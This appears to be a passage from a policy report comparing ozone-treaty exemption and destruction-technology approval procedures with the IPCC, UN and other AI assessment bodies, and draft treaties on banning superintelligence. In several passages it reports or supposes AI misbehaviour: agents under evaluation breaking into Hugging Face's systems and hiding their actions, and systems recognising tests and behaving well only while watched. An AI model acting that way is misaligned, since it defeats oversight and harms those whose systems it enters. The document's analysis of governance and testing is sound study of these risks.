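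Gareau argues that the criteria made the strategy possible, because a country only had to show what losing methyl bromide would do to particular users and their markets. He sees the change from the essential-use test as a shift from protecting the public to protecting private profits. He reports that the Dominican Republic accused the United States of trying to prolong its dominance of the industry, and that many Latin American and African countries said the American requests made it impossible to discuss their own phase-out.

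The argument about the criteria seems right. A test based on market disruption is easiest to pass for a large industry that has done little to prepare, because refusing it an exemption would cause the most disruption. AI companies could easily pass such a test. If their customers had come to depend on ever more capable systems, refusing to allow the next one would disrupt a very large market, whatever the risks of building it.

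It is harder to show that California's growers did not need the exemptions. Gareau concedes that they faced practical obstacles, including buffer-zone rules, difficult terrain and the cost of switching. Economists also disagreed about how much a ban would cost, so American officials could cite whichever studies suited them. In the 2017 article, Gareau explains that studies of an abrupt ban predicted heavy losses, while studies of a gradual ban predicted small ones because growers would learn as they went and the market for alternatives would improve.

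Later events support the more optimistic forecasts. Mayfield and Norman (2012), in *Moving away from methyl bromide*, found that Californian strawberry growers' yields, acreage, exports, revenues and market share all rose as their use of the chemical fell, despite a recession and more competition from Mexico. This was contrary to the industry's predictions, and it undermines the claim that strawberry growing depended on methyl bromide. But the growers had several years of shrinking exemptions in which to adapt, so their success does not prove that a complete ban in 2005 would have been harmless.

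The decline in exemptions is the best evidence against Gareau's criticism, which he first published when the American amount was still above 5,000 tonnes. The total for all parties fell by 76% in the first five years. The CFC exemptions, under the stricter essential-use test, fell by about half in their first five years and then stalled. Methyl bromide may have fallen faster partly because the parties authorised more for 2005 than users needed, which inflated the starting point. Even so, the weak criterion did not keep exemptions going indefinitely, and the share of the United States, the most powerful applicant, fell to zero.

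### New rules for applicants and reviewers

The parties began to tighten the process at the same meeting that approved the first exemptions. Under Decision Ex.I/4, governments with exemptions had to account for their stocks and submit, by February 2006, a national plan for phasing out critical uses. The plan had to explain how the government would speed up the approval and adoption of alternatives, and it had to aim to avoid any increase in consumption except in unforeseen circumstances.

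Later in 2004 the parties adopted new working procedures for the methyl bromide committee. According to UNEP, the committee now had to state whether each request fully met Decision IX/6 and explain the economic basis for its view. It uses standard assumptions, such as the dose a grower needs, and the parties must approve any change to these before the year the committee applies it. For a repeated request, the committee starts from the amount the parties last approved. From 2008 the parties told the committee to reach its recommendations by consensus, after a full discussion among all available members.

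These rules address the problems of 2003 and 2004. If everyone knows the assumptions in advance, the experts have less room to bargain over a particular country's tonnage, and a government that wants more than last year has to explain why. The rules also make requests from different countries easier to compare.

It is less clear how much the reforms contributed to the decline. In every year from 2005 to 2014, the parties authorised at least about 80% of the total that industrialised countries requested. The exemptions shrank mainly because governments asked for less each year. They may have done so because they expected a stricter review, or because their farmers had found other ways to control pests.

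The reforms left the final decision with the parties. Their decision on Canada's last exemption describes the committee's reports as independent and robust, and adds that all parties "should strive to respect" the results.

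## Approved destruction technologies: the ozone treaty's closest thing to a safety certificate

The Montreal Protocol has a procedure for approving processes that destroy unwanted chemicals. Experts judge whether the equipment works, regardless of need, whereas experts who review exemption requests judge how badly the applicant needs the chemical. The parties set up the procedure in Copenhagen in 1992, at the same meeting as the essential-use test, and have kept a list of approved processes ever since.

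### What approval is worth

The treaty defines a country's production as the amount it makes minus the amount it destroys with technologies the parties have approved. (It also subtracts chemicals that manufacturers use up completely in making other chemicals.) A country with a limit of 70 tonnes could make 100 tonnes if it destroyed 30 in an approved process. If it destroyed the 30 tonnes in some other way, they would still count as production and the country would exceed its limit.

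The parties therefore have to be careful about what they approve. If an approved process let half the chemical escape, countries could exceed their limits while their official figures stayed within them.

The rule is stricter for HFC-23, a by-product of making certain refrigerants. Countries bound by the Kigali Amendment must destroy it as far as practicable, using only approved technologies. For most chemicals, a country needs to use an approved technology only if it wants credit for the destruction.

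### One number for approval, several for advice

The parties approve a process on a single measure, its destruction and removal efficiency. Testers feed a known mass of the chemical into the equipment and measure how much of it comes out in the exhaust gas:

efficiency = (mass fed in − mass in the exhaust) ÷ mass fed in

UNEP's *Draft decision on destruction technologies for controlled substances* (2026) gives the required destruction efficiencies. For concentrated sources, such as refrigerant drained from an air conditioner, the minimum is 99.99%, so no more than 100 grams of each tonne may escape. For dilute sources, such as the foam in an old refrigerator, the minimum is 95%, so up to 50 kilograms of each tonne of the chemical may escape. Municipal waste incinerators are approved only for dilute sources.

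The technology panel also compares each process with advisory limits. Dioxins and furans, toxic compounds that can form when chlorine-containing material burns, should stay below 0.2 nanograms per cubic metre of exhaust for concentrated sources, with each compound weighted by its toxicity. In 2002, a task force of the panel suggested limits of 100 milligrams per cubic metre for hydrogen chloride and carbon monoxide, 50 for dust and 5 for hydrogen fluoride. The experts adjust the measurements to a standard oxygen content so that an operator can't pass by diluting the exhaust with air. The equipment should also be able to process at least one kilogram an hour.

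In *Decision XXX/6* (2018), the parties noted that efficiency is the criterion for approval. They only suggested that governments consider the panel's advice on other pollutants when writing their own regulations. A process that destroyed CFCs thoroughly but emitted too much dioxin could apparently still be approved, leaving national authorities to protect the people living nearby.

The parties certify that a process destroys the chemical, but they leave most of what people living near a plant would call safety to national law, so "safety certificate" is a generous description. TEAP (2026) opens with a disclaimer that the panel's members do not endorse the "performance, worker safety, or environmental acceptability" of any technical option they discuss.

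Approval also doesn't guarantee that a particular plant works well. The European list of approved processes, *Destruction technologies referred to in Article 22(1)* (2017), says the efficiency figure is what a technology can achieve and does not always reflect its day-to-day performance, which national standards control. The parties have a code of good practice for plant operators, but they acknowledged in 2018 that it "does not provide a framework that can be used for comprehensive verification".

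### Canada's steam plasma arc

The most recent approval took about a year. In November 2025 Canada asked the panel to evaluate a patented process called steam plasma arc. An electric arc heats steam until it becomes a plasma, a gas so hot that its molecules break into highly reactive fragments. These break the refrigerant down, mostly into small molecules such as carbon monoxide, hydrogen chloride and hydrogen fluoride. A second, cooler stage oxidises the products.

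The medical and chemicals committee handled the request in these steps:

1. Three members with relevant experience reviewed Canada's confidential data independently of one another.
2. The committee asked Canada for clarifications, and the three reviewers revised their evaluations in the light of the answers.
3. Two more experts, one from the committee and one from the panel, reviewed the submission and the three evaluations.
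4. The whole committee discussed the case and reached consensus on a recommendation.

The experts relied on measurements that Canada had submitted, the confidential part of which outsiders could not check, and ran no tests of their own in any of these steps.

The measurements covered CFC-11, CFC-12, HCFC-22 and HFC-134a. TEAP reports that the process beat the 99.99% requirement by at least a factor of ten for each chemical, so no more than about 10 grams escaped from each tonne. Dioxins and the other pollutants were below the advisory limits. The equipment processed 30 to 50 kilograms an hour, depending on the chemical, compared with the minimum of one.

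The committee also had to decide whether the process was new, because the parties approve types of process, not individual machines. The parties had already approved argon and nitrogen plasma arcs, which can also use steam. Canada explained that in its process the steam itself forms the plasma, while the other gas only protects an electrode. The committee accepted this and proposed a new category. In 2023, by contrast, the parties removed portable plasma arc as a separate entry in *Decision XXXV/5* because it was a kind of nitrogen plasma arc, which was already on the list.

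In July 2026 Canada presented a draft decision to the Open-ended Working Group in Bangkok. According to UNEP's *Report of the forty-eighth meeting of the Open-ended Working Group* (2026), everyone who spoke supported it. Canada's delegate said that the technology had seen only minor use and was not yet in full commercial operation. Another delegate said that it was extremely expensive and used a lot of energy, and that some developing countries could not afford it without financial help. That delegate was asking for money and training, which gave the parties no reason to refuse, since cost is not part of the test. Canada also did not have to show that the world needed another way to destroy refrigerants, although the approved list already had 16. The Ozone Secretariat reported that the parties approved the technology in Kigali in November.

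### When the data are missing

The machine received approval for three groups of chemicals and a deferral for six, depending on whether Canada had supplied measurements. Canada's submission stated that more than 60 compounds had gone through the process in tests, including some that contain bromine, but it included no data for those. The committee therefore wrote "unable to assess" for halons, carbon tetrachloride, methyl chloroform, methyl bromide, HFC-23 and a group of less common CFCs. The draft decision listed these as "not determined".

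When a process lacks approval for a group of chemicals, its status is usually "not determined". For concentrated sources, the table in the 2026 draft covers 16 processes and nine groups of chemicals, or 144 combinations. The parties have approved 99 of these, counting the three for steam plasma arc. Another 43 are "not determined", and only two are "not approved": cement kilns and reactor cracking, both for halons.

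A destruction technology's approval status can stay undetermined for years. In 2018 the parties approved cement kilns for destroying HFCs other than HFC-23, and invited more information about that gas. In 2023 they approved cement kilns for foam and other dilute sources, but in 2026 the entry for HFC-23 was still "not determined".

Even a promising technology is not approved without enough data. In 2011 a task force recommended four processes but had too little information to recommend a fifth, which *Decision XXIII/12* says the task force "deemed to hold high potential". The parties approved the four. If they had been judging need, the fifth's potential might have counted, as growers' predictions did with methyl bromide.

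Approval for one group of chemicals doesn't automatically extend to another. After the parties added HFCs to the treaty in 2016, they asked for an assessment of which existing processes could destroy them, and a task force reported in TEAP (2018). Later that year the parties approved 12 processes for most HFCs but only eight for HFC-23. Microwave plasma is approved for CFCs but still not for HFCs.

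The rule behind these approvals doesn't depend on chemistry, so an AI certifier could adopt it. The applicant supplies the evidence, and the certifier withholds approval until it has that evidence. If a company claimed to have tested a system in 60 ways but submitted results for only four, it would get credit for four.

The ozone procedure is less strict once a process has passed. Unlike an exemption, which expires, an approved process stays on the list until the parties remove it, and the panel reviews destruction technologies only if compelling new information becomes available. According to the UNEP Ozone Secretariat, the panel must report to the parties in 2027 on which existing destruction facilities can accept refrigerants from abroad and under what conditions. Nobody has asked it to check whether those facilities still reach 99.99%. This seems tolerable for furnaces, whose chemistry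 does not change from year to year, but it would be a poor rule for AI systems that their developers keep retraining.

### Why experts can certify a furnace

The procedure works partly because everyone agrees on what to measure. The damage depends on how much of the chemical escapes, which instruments can measure. The parties also fixed the threshold in advance, so the reviewers only had to compare Canada's results with it.

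Even this efficiency figure covers only the chemical that went in, so a process could score well while turning part of it into another harmful gas. TEAP notes that broken molecules can recombine in this way, sometimes into other controlled substances, and that steam helps prevent this. Chemists know about the problem and can also look for those gases.

People testing a superintelligent system could also measure many things, such as how often it disobeyed instructions or tried to get out of its test environment. But these measurements would be much weaker evidence of what people care about than the results of a furnace test. People would want to know how the system would behave outside the test, with more power and more opportunities, and no measurement is known to predict that. Unlike a refrigerant, a highly capable AI system might also recognise a test and behave well until it was over.

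The ozone experts also had results from the actual equipment, running at a realistic rate. They extrapolated from tests on two CFCs, one HCFC and one HFC to recommend approval for five CFCs, dozens of HCFCs and 17 HFCs. That is reasonable because chemists understand how related compounds break down, and because the results left a wide margin. The experts did not extend the approval to HFC-23, whose molecules are harder to break apart.

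Ball objected that testers could examine a superintelligence only after somebody had built it. They could test a weaker system and extrapolate, but they have no theory comparable to the chemistry of refrigerants for predicting how much changes as a system becomes more capable. The differences that matter most might appear only in the stronger system. A test of superintelligence would therefore share this advantage only if governments first permitted someone to build one for testing, and by then they would already have taken much of the risk.

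Finally, a failed test of a furnace does little harm. If the steam plasma arc had destroyed nothing for an hour, it would have released at most 50 kilograms of gas, about as much as 2,500 CFC inhalers contained. The operators could then have switched it off, repaired it and tried again. An applicant can therefore keep testing until the process works, and the parties can wait for good data without worrying about how the applicant gets them.

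Developers can test today's weaker AI systems in much the same way, since they can usually correct a failure. They could test a superintelligent system this way only if they could keep it confined and shut it down whatever it did, and whether they could is one of the main things the test would have to establish.

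## The IPCC and the AI panels modelled on it: assessment without a decision attached

The ozone experts recommended Canada's steam plasma arc a few months before a meeting of governments that had the power to approve it. The IPCC has no such meeting to report to. It belongs to no treaty and reports to governments in general. It was created four years before the 1992 UN climate convention, under which countries negotiate about emissions. Since 2023 governments have set up two international bodies to assess AI, and neither body's assessments are tied to a decision.

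### How climate findings reach the negotiators

The convention's parties meet every year, and a subsidiary body on science considers new IPCC reports and drafts a response. Like the ozone parties, they have promised to review their commitments in light of the best available science. But they have no equivalent of Article 2(9), which lets the ozone parties change a limit for everyone after such a review. Under the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, the parties could change a country's emissions target only with that country's written consent. Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, each country sets its own target.

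The climate parties also decide by consensus. They never agreed on a voting rule, so they have applied their draft rules of procedure without one since their first conference in 1995. A chair can sometimes overrule a lone objector, as one did with Bolivia in 2010, but a small group of countries can usually stop a decision. The ozone parties nearly always reach consensus too, but they can vote if they don't reach it.

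Governments have more control over the IPCC's text than over the ozone panels' reports. Tony Oweke, who represented 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, writes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that governments help to define the IPCC's questions, review its drafts and approve its summaries, while the scientists remain responsible for the evidence. He adds that approval has become harder as climate change has become more politicised. Governments therefore spend a great deal of effort on the wording of these documents, even though the documents don't change anyone's obligations.

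### The 1.5-degree goal

The climate parties agreed in Cancún in 2010 to a goal of keeping warming below 2°C, and to review by 2015 whether to strengthen it to 1.5°C. Small island states, some of which may not survive 2°C of warming, had pressed for the lower figure. The review included a "structured expert dialogue" from 2013 to 2015, in which more than 70 experts, including IPCC authors, answered delegates' questions face to face.

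A Swiss scientist and a Chinese economist ran the dialogue and published its final report in May 2015. They concluded that 2°C was not a safe level of warming and that governments should treat it as a limit to defend. They admitted that the evidence on 1.5°C was less robust, but advised pushing the limit as low as possible. The following month, delegates in Bonn could not agree on what to conclude from the report and left the matter to the Paris conference. In December, the parties wrote into the Paris Agreement that they would hold warming "well below 2°C" and pursue efforts to limit it to 1.5°C.

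This is probably the closest that climate negotiators have come to the ozone method. The parties asked a fairly specific question, experts answered it, and the parties changed the goal. It is unclear how much the experts' answer mattered, since the island states and their allies were also bargaining hard and might have won the concession anyway. The parties asked the IPCC for a full report on 1.5°C only in the decision that adopted the Paris Agreement, so they set the goal before they had the main assessment of it. The goal also applied to the world as a whole and did not require any country to emit less than it had already offered.

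In October 2018, the IPCC reported that the world would have to cut carbon dioxide emissions by about 45% from 2010 levels by 2030 and reach net zero around 2050 to keep warming to 1.5°C. At the climate conference in Katowice that December, most countries wanted the subsidiary body on science to "welcome" the report. Saudi Arabia, the United States, Russia and Kuwait would agree only to "note" it. The chair found no wording that everyone could accept, and the body put off the item until its next session. In the conference's final decision, the parties welcomed the report's "timely completion" and invited countries to use it.

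The four objectors belong to the IPCC, whose member governments had approved the report's summary line by line only two months earlier. In Katowice the objectors mainly refused to show enthusiasm for the findings rather than disputing them, and approving a summary doesn't oblige a government to be enthusiastic about it. The choice of verb had no legal effect on anyone's emissions. It may have seemed worth fighting over because a warmer word could have helped other countries demand deeper cuts later, and because the delegates had little else to decide about the report. The ozone parties, by contrast, can argue about the number of tonnes when they discuss an exemption.

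### The 2023 stocktake

The strongest link between the IPCC and a climate decision is the global stocktake, a review of collective progress that the Paris Agreement requires every five years. Each country must then submit a new target "informed by" the outcome. The first stocktake ended in Dubai in December 2023. The parties' decision used figures from the IPCC's latest assessment to state that limiting warming to 1.5°C would require cutting global greenhouse gas emissions by 43% from 2019 levels by 2030 and by 60% by 2035. The parties also called on countries to contribute to a transition away from fossil fuels, though "in a nationally determined manner".

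Like the ozone parties' four-yearly review, the stocktake has a fixed timetable and a result that countries are legally required to take into account. But the stocktake covers only the world's total, and each country decides what that total implies for its own target. Fewer than 20 of the agreement's 195 parties submitted their new targets by the February 2025 deadline.

The connection to a decision has also caused a problem for the IPCC, because some governments have a reason to want an assessment late when they expect it to influence a decision. At several meetings from 2024 onwards, its member governments failed to agree on whether the next reports should be ready for the second stocktake, in 2028.

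### Neutral experts in both systems

The ozone panels, like the IPCC, are meant to be neutral, though people sometimes contrast the two by saying that the ozone panels tell governments what to do. The technology panel may not recommend policy, and the terms of reference reproduced by the UNEP Ozone Secretariat require its committees' reports to be "comprehensive, objective and policy-neutral".

The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) gives neutrality as one reason to use the IPCC as a model for AI. Governments regulate AI very differently, so an assessment body that took no side would cause fewer political disputes. The paper also warns that researchers did not yet know or agree on enough about AI to recommend policies. Both are good reasons for neutrality, but neither makes the IPCC a better model than the ozone panels.

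The two systems differ more in who asks the questions and how specific those questions are. The IPCC's member governments agree on the outline of an assessment that may cover the whole physical science of climate change. The ozone parties also commission broad assessments, but in between they ask narrower questions, such as how much HCFC industrialised countries will still need for fire protection after 2020. To answer such a question, the technology panel can appoint a temporary task force, which generally lasts no more than a year.

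The Montreal Protocol's parties can also do more with the answer. "A working substitute exists for this inhaler" is as neutral as anything in an IPCC report. It counts against an exemption only because the parties set the criteria beforehand and meet every year to rule on requests. The IPCC could answer equally narrow questions, but the climate parties have no rule for granting or refusing permission based on the answers.

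### Whether climate was simply harder

A sceptic could reply that the institutions made little difference. A fairly small industry made CFCs, and its largest companies could sell the replacements. Fossil fuels supply about four-fifths of the world's energy, and some governments depend on the income from them. Cass Sunstein explained the ozone treaty by national self-interest and applied the same reasoning to climate. On the estimates he used, the Kyoto Protocol would have cost the United States many times what it gained. If negotiators had tried to let two-thirds of the climate treaty's parties tighten every country's limits, the countries with the most to lose would probably have stayed out.

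On this view, climate institutions are weak because the problem is difficult. The view has some merit, since oil exporters were among the countries that resisted a voting rule for the climate convention. States tend to accept strong procedures when they don't expect them to hurt much.

HFCs offer a partial test, because both systems have dealt with them. The Kyoto Protocol covered HFCs, but a country could meet its target by cutting other greenhouse gases instead, and developing countries had no targets. The Kigali Amendment to the ozone treaty set a binding schedule specifically for HFCs, and it included developing countries. The gases were the same, so the ozone treaty's panels, fund and yearly meetings probably helped. But HFCs are also one of the easier parts of the climate problem, with few producers and a good supply of substitutes, so we can't infer from them what the ozone parties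 would have done about coal.

Methyl bromide provides the opposite test of the argument, because the institutions stayed the same while the problem got harder. The process came under severe strain but survived, and the exemptions eventually ended. The two cases suggest that the ozone procedures help with moderately hard problems but should not be expected to overcome the resistance of the world's largest industries.

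Superintelligence looks more like fossil fuels than CFCs in this respect, because the companies and governments that want it expect enormous gains. But a conditional ban could be lifted only if governments had already agreed to it and complied. The sceptic's objection therefore counts more against the ban's prospects than against having experts advise on lifting it. The objection would still matter once the ban was in force, because the pressure for permission would continue.

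### Two bodies that assess AI

The *International AI Safety Report* began at a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in Britain, where governments asked for a shared scientific account of the most advanced AI. The Carnegie Endowment noted that the IPCC had inspired the project. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, chairs the report. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote the second edition. Bengio also co-chairs the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN panel) with the Philippine journalist Maria Ressa. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) created that panel.

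| | International AI Safety Report | UN panel |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Emerging risks of the most capable general-purpose AI | Opportunities, risks and impacts of AI outside the military |
| People | More than 100 experts, including advisers whom over 30 countries and international organisations nominated | 40 experts whom the General Assembly appointed for three years |
| Control of the text | The chair and the writing team | The panel |
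| Policy advice | No specific recommendations | "Policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" |
| Main output in 2026 | Second edition, February | Preliminary report, July; first thematic brief, September |
| Where the findings go | Governments in general, and the series of AI summits | A yearly UN conference, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance |

Both bodies work faster than the IPCC. The Safety Report's team found a yearly edition too slow, so it issued two shorter updates in October and November 2025, according to PR Newswire's *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released* (2025). The UN panel can publish briefs between its annual reports, though Oweke points out that these go through less scientific scrutiny.

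Governments don't approve either body's text, so in this respect both are more like the ozone panels than the IPCC. Oweke reports that developing countries wanted governments to have a loose role in guiding the UN panel, while industrialised countries fiercely opposed any channel for government influence. Nearly everyone wanted to protect the panel from technology companies, yet four of its 40 members work mainly for large American ones. Members must disclose conflicts of interest, and no more than two may share an employer or a nationality.

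Independence from government approval has a drawback. The IPCC's approval sessions are slow and often unpleasant, but they commit governments to the findings, at least on paper. The parties to the Montreal Protocol don't commit themselves to their panels' findings this way, and don't need to, because they vote on or agree to decisions afterwards. The AI bodies have neither arrangement, so a government can ignore their reports without contradicting anything it approved.

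The UN panel's work on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, is an example. In the summer of 2026, agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. By 21 September the panel had published an assessment, which it summarised in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026). The immediate lesson was that people had neglected basic cybersecurity. The panel was more concerned that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they have done. It concluded that stopping this incident gives no assurance that humans can reliably control AI agents, particularly as the agents become more capable.

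The UN panel worked quickly and carefully on an important question. It did not predict a severe loss of control, nor did it treat the uncertainty as evidence of safety. But no government had to respond. The panel released its brief as world leaders gathered in New York, and none of their meetings was responsible for acting on it. By contrast, the ozone parties had their panels' finding on HFC-23 on the agenda in Kigali and adopted a mild decision on it.

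### What becomes of the AI findings

No binding decision depends on either body's findings. The Safety Report has no formal recipient beyond the governments that support it. The UN panel presents its annual report at the Global Dialogue, which lasts up to two days. At the launch of the preliminary report, a speaker said the first Dialogue would "begin to turn science into shared action", according to a United Nations transcript. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* puts attendance in Geneva in July 2026 at more than 3,000 people, with delegations from 163 countries. The result was a summary by the two co-chairs of the discussions, which included unequal access to AI, human rights and the protection of children.

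Under the founding resolution, the co-chairs of the second Dialogue, due in New York in May 2027, must consult governments to agree on "common understandings on priority areas" for governing AI. These will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 UN agreement that led to the panel. At that review, the General Assembly may also decide whether to continue the panel's terms of reference. The most definite decision scheduled is therefore about the panel's future, and a common understanding on priorities would still be far from a limit that anyone could tighten or lift.

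The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* warns that governments which hold off regulating AI until the science is settled may wait too long. The Safety Report describes much the same dilemma. Without a ban, development continues while experts gather evidence. Under a ban that stays until scientists agree that superintelligence is safe to build, waiting for evidence would be much less dangerous, because nobody could lawfully build it in the meantime.

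Bengio came close to addressing the Statement on Superintelligence's first condition when the report came out. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) quotes him as warning that science "currently cannot guarantee" that increasingly capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm. If a ban were in force and the panel were charged with advising on it, such a finding would be a reason to keep the ban. It would not settle a particular developer's request, because it concerns AI in general and not that developer's design.

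Neither body could easily assess such a request now. The UN panel's mandate is to synthesise existing research, and the resolution gives it no right to examine a company's systems. The Carnegie Endowment thought that any scientific body for AI would have to negotiate standing access to the latest models. Such access is becoming more necessary. Bengio and colleagues report that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, so dangerous capabilities could go unnoticed before release. The UN panel is also not allowed to consider military AI, which would exclude a superintelligence that an army was building.

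Giving the panel more power would be difficult. The UN General Assembly adopted the founding resolution without a vote, but the Trump administration later objected to how the UN had chosen the members. According to the Inquirer, a Philippine newspaper, an American representative said, "We will not cede authority over AI to international bodies" that authoritarian regimes might influence. The United States, which has the leading AI companies, raised this objection even though the panel only gives advice, and it would object more strongly to a panel whose advice led to binding decisions.

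### The ozone panels in proposals for AI

The IPCC remains the usual model. In *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*, a report for the World Internet Conference, Zeng, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues (2025) call the IPCC's way of informing policy with science a blueprint for assessing the risks of AI. They look to the International Atomic Energy Agency as a model for inspections and to the World Trade Organization for settling disputes.

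A few authors have mentioned the ozone panels. *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, published in July 2023 by Ho, Barnhart, Bengio and colleagues, proposed a Commission on Frontier AI to build scientific consensus on opportunities and risks. A footnote lists the ozone treaty's Scientific Assessment Panel as a similar institution, along with the IPCC and its counterpart for biodiversity. The panel's work is mainly descriptive, which suits a body meant to build consensus. The footnote does not list the treaty's technology panel. The paper assigns standard-setting, and possibly the certification of developers, to a separate organisation, for which it cites the bodies that oversee civil aviation and nuclear energy.

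The Carnegie Endowment went a little further and suggested dividing the work among separate panels for different aspects of AI, modelled on the three ozone panels, so that assessments could keep up with the technology. The paper also notes that the ozone panels were created under a treaty, which it lists as one of several options for setting up such a body. For a conditional ban, the treaty is the most important feature of the ozone model. Without one, governments could copy all three panels, including their balance of members and neutrality rules, and still have no meeting that could act on the experts' findings.

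## What the draft AI agreements say about lifting a ban

People who propose limits on AI have worked out how to impose them in much more detail than how to lift them. The fullest text is the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, examines how such a treaty could end and recommends that it expire after five years. In the autumn of 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, two leading AI companies, published their own plans, and the *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* reached the US Congress.

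The table shows how each proposal answers four questions about permission.

| Proposal | Who applies? | Who assesses? | Who decides? | What if they disagree? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft treaty: ending the ban | Nobody, though any member state can suggest an amendment | Not specified | The United States and China together | The ban stays |
| Draft treaty: permitting one activity | Not specified | The treaty's technical body | The head of that body, unless the United States or China vetoes it | The ordinary limits apply |
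| Five-year agreement | Nobody | A new international organisation | Member states agree on conditions, and the organisation judges whether the world has met them | The limits lapse unless member states agree to extend them |
| Altman and Brockman's capability limits | A laboratory that wants to pass the next threshold | Left open | Left open | Left open |
| Amodei's pacing laws | Laboratories assess their own risks | Outside testers and evaluators inside the laboratories | The government, which can block training | Training goes ahead unless the government blocks it |
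| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Nobody | Nobody | Congress, by changing the law | The ban stays |

### The draft treaty's limits on training

Under Article I of the draft treaty, each member state promises not to develop superintelligence "by any means". Because nobody can confidently predict how capable a new system will be, the treaty also limits the number of arithmetic operations a developer may use to train it, which is easier to measure.

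- **Up to 10²² operations:** anyone may train a system without supervision. Sixteen H100s, a common type of AI chip, cost about $500,000 in 2025 and would take roughly a week to perform that many.
- **Between 10²² and 10²⁴:** the developer's government must report the training run beforehand and give the technical body access to all the code and data. Inspectors from the United States and China, both present at the site, must approve the run in writing. The developer may use only methods on an approved list.
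- **Above 10²⁴:** training is illegal. The same sixteen chips would need about two years to get that far.

A separate limit of 10²³ applies to further training of systems that existed before the treaty. Anyone can already download many of these, and governments could not get them back.

The limits are strict even by 2025 standards. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, three times what the treaty would allow. The drafters wanted a margin because better methods reduce the number of operations needed for a given level of ability, by two-thirds each year according to an estimate they cite. For the same reason, the treaty would prohibit much of the research on training methods and chips.

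The approval procedure for medium-sized runs looks like a licensing system, in which reviewers consider evidence about a particular project and can refuse it. The draft article requires approval, but the drafters' commentary on it describes only a duty to report. Either way, the procedure covers only systems that the drafters think are too small to be dangerous.

### The technical body and the vetoes

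The technical body would track chips, inspect data centres and test the systems that developers train within the limits, partly to find out whether the limits need to change. It could ask for copies of a system during training and order a pause if it saw worrying behaviour. The ozone treaty's technology panel has no power to demand data from a company, so the draft is much stronger than the ozone model on this point.

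The technical body would be less independent than the ozone panels. It would answer to an Executive Council whose first members would be the United States and China. The two governments would appoint the body's head, the Director-General, for four years, could dismiss that person early, and would pay the body's regular budget. The Council would act by consensus, and each member could veto the technical body's decisions. Scher and colleagues accept this concentration of power because they think no treaty could work without both countries.

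The technical body can change the training limits, subject to those vetoes. If "inaction poses a security risk", the Director-General can immediately change the training limits, the size of chip clusters that inspectors must monitor, and the boundaries of forbidden research. These emergency changes lapse after thirty days unless the Council approves them.

The vetoes protect whatever limit is already in place. If the technical body wanted to raise the limit and China objected, the limit would not change. But if the Director-General lowered it in an emergency and the United States objected, the higher limit would return within thirty days. Scher and colleagues emphasise that the need for consensus protects the treaty from pressure to weaken it, but it also lets one country block a stricter limit. The ozone parties can outvote a country that holds out, whereas each new Council member under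 the draft treaty would add another veto.

The drafters evidently expect emergency changes to tighten limits, but their wording would also allow the Director-General to raise one. If a country outside the treaty seemed close to building superintelligence, someone might argue that keeping members from catching up was a security risk. Thirty days of unrestricted AI training might do a lot of damage that a later veto could not undo.

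### Carve-outs

Article IV(4) is the draft's closest equivalent to a Montreal Protocol exemption. It lets the technical body authorise carve-outs for driverless cars, medical technology, safety evaluations and anything else the Director-General considers safe. A carve-out could let a developer train above 10²⁴ operations under supervision, or create a presumption that inspectors will approve a medium-sized training run. Either Council member can veto any carve-out.

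Applicants for an essential-use exemption from the ozone treaty must meet four published conditions, and the exemption expires. Article IV(4) of the draft AI agreement has no criteria beyond the Director-General's view of what is safe, no application procedure and no expiry date. The drafters left many details for negotiators to settle later in annexes, so some of these gaps may exist because the draft is unfinished.

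Two differences seem more basic. The ozone parties must agree to an exemption before it exists, whereas a carve-out stands unless the United States or China objects. The carve-out also depends only on safety, not on whether the applicant needs it. That seems right for AI, since needing a system does not make it less dangerous.

The exception for safety evaluations could permit some of the research that Ball thought a ban would prevent, such as experiments on systems stronger than the treaty otherwise allows. Researchers or their organisations may also ask the technical body's research division, on which every member state has a representative, to move the boundary between permitted and forbidden research. This seems to be the only provision in the draft that lets a researcher or laboratory request a change in its own name.

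Neither route leads to permission for superintelligence, because Article I prohibits it separately. The treaty defines superintelligence as any AI so capable that it "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". A perfectly obedient system with that ability would be illegal, even if experts proved that it would never use it. Governments would have to amend the treaty to permit even a safe superintelligence.

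### How the treaty's ban would end

Scher and colleagues want the ban to last until AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous, which they think could take decades. They suggest four possible conditions for lifting it:

1. Alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, has a record of solving its problems over several years.
2. There is an established consensus about how well the methods for aligning superintelligence work.
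3. Strong controls prevent people from misusing dangerous AI or spreading it.
4. Governments have created a globally monitored project that develops AI with due caution.

Leaders could add conditions on unemployment, concentration of power or international stability. The list appears in the paper that accompanies the treaty, not in the treaty's fifteen articles. The treaty has unlimited duration. All members would hold a conference every three years to review how well it was working, but the drafters give nobody the job of finding out whether researchers have reached a consensus. The technical body would be the obvious candidate.

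Ending the ban would take an amendment. Any member can propose one, but it takes effect only if the Executive Council adopts it by consensus, and no other member has to ratify it. The United States and China could therefore legalise superintelligence over the objections of every other government, or keep the ban when every other government thought the conditions for lifting it had been met. No two countries have comparable power under the ozone treaty.

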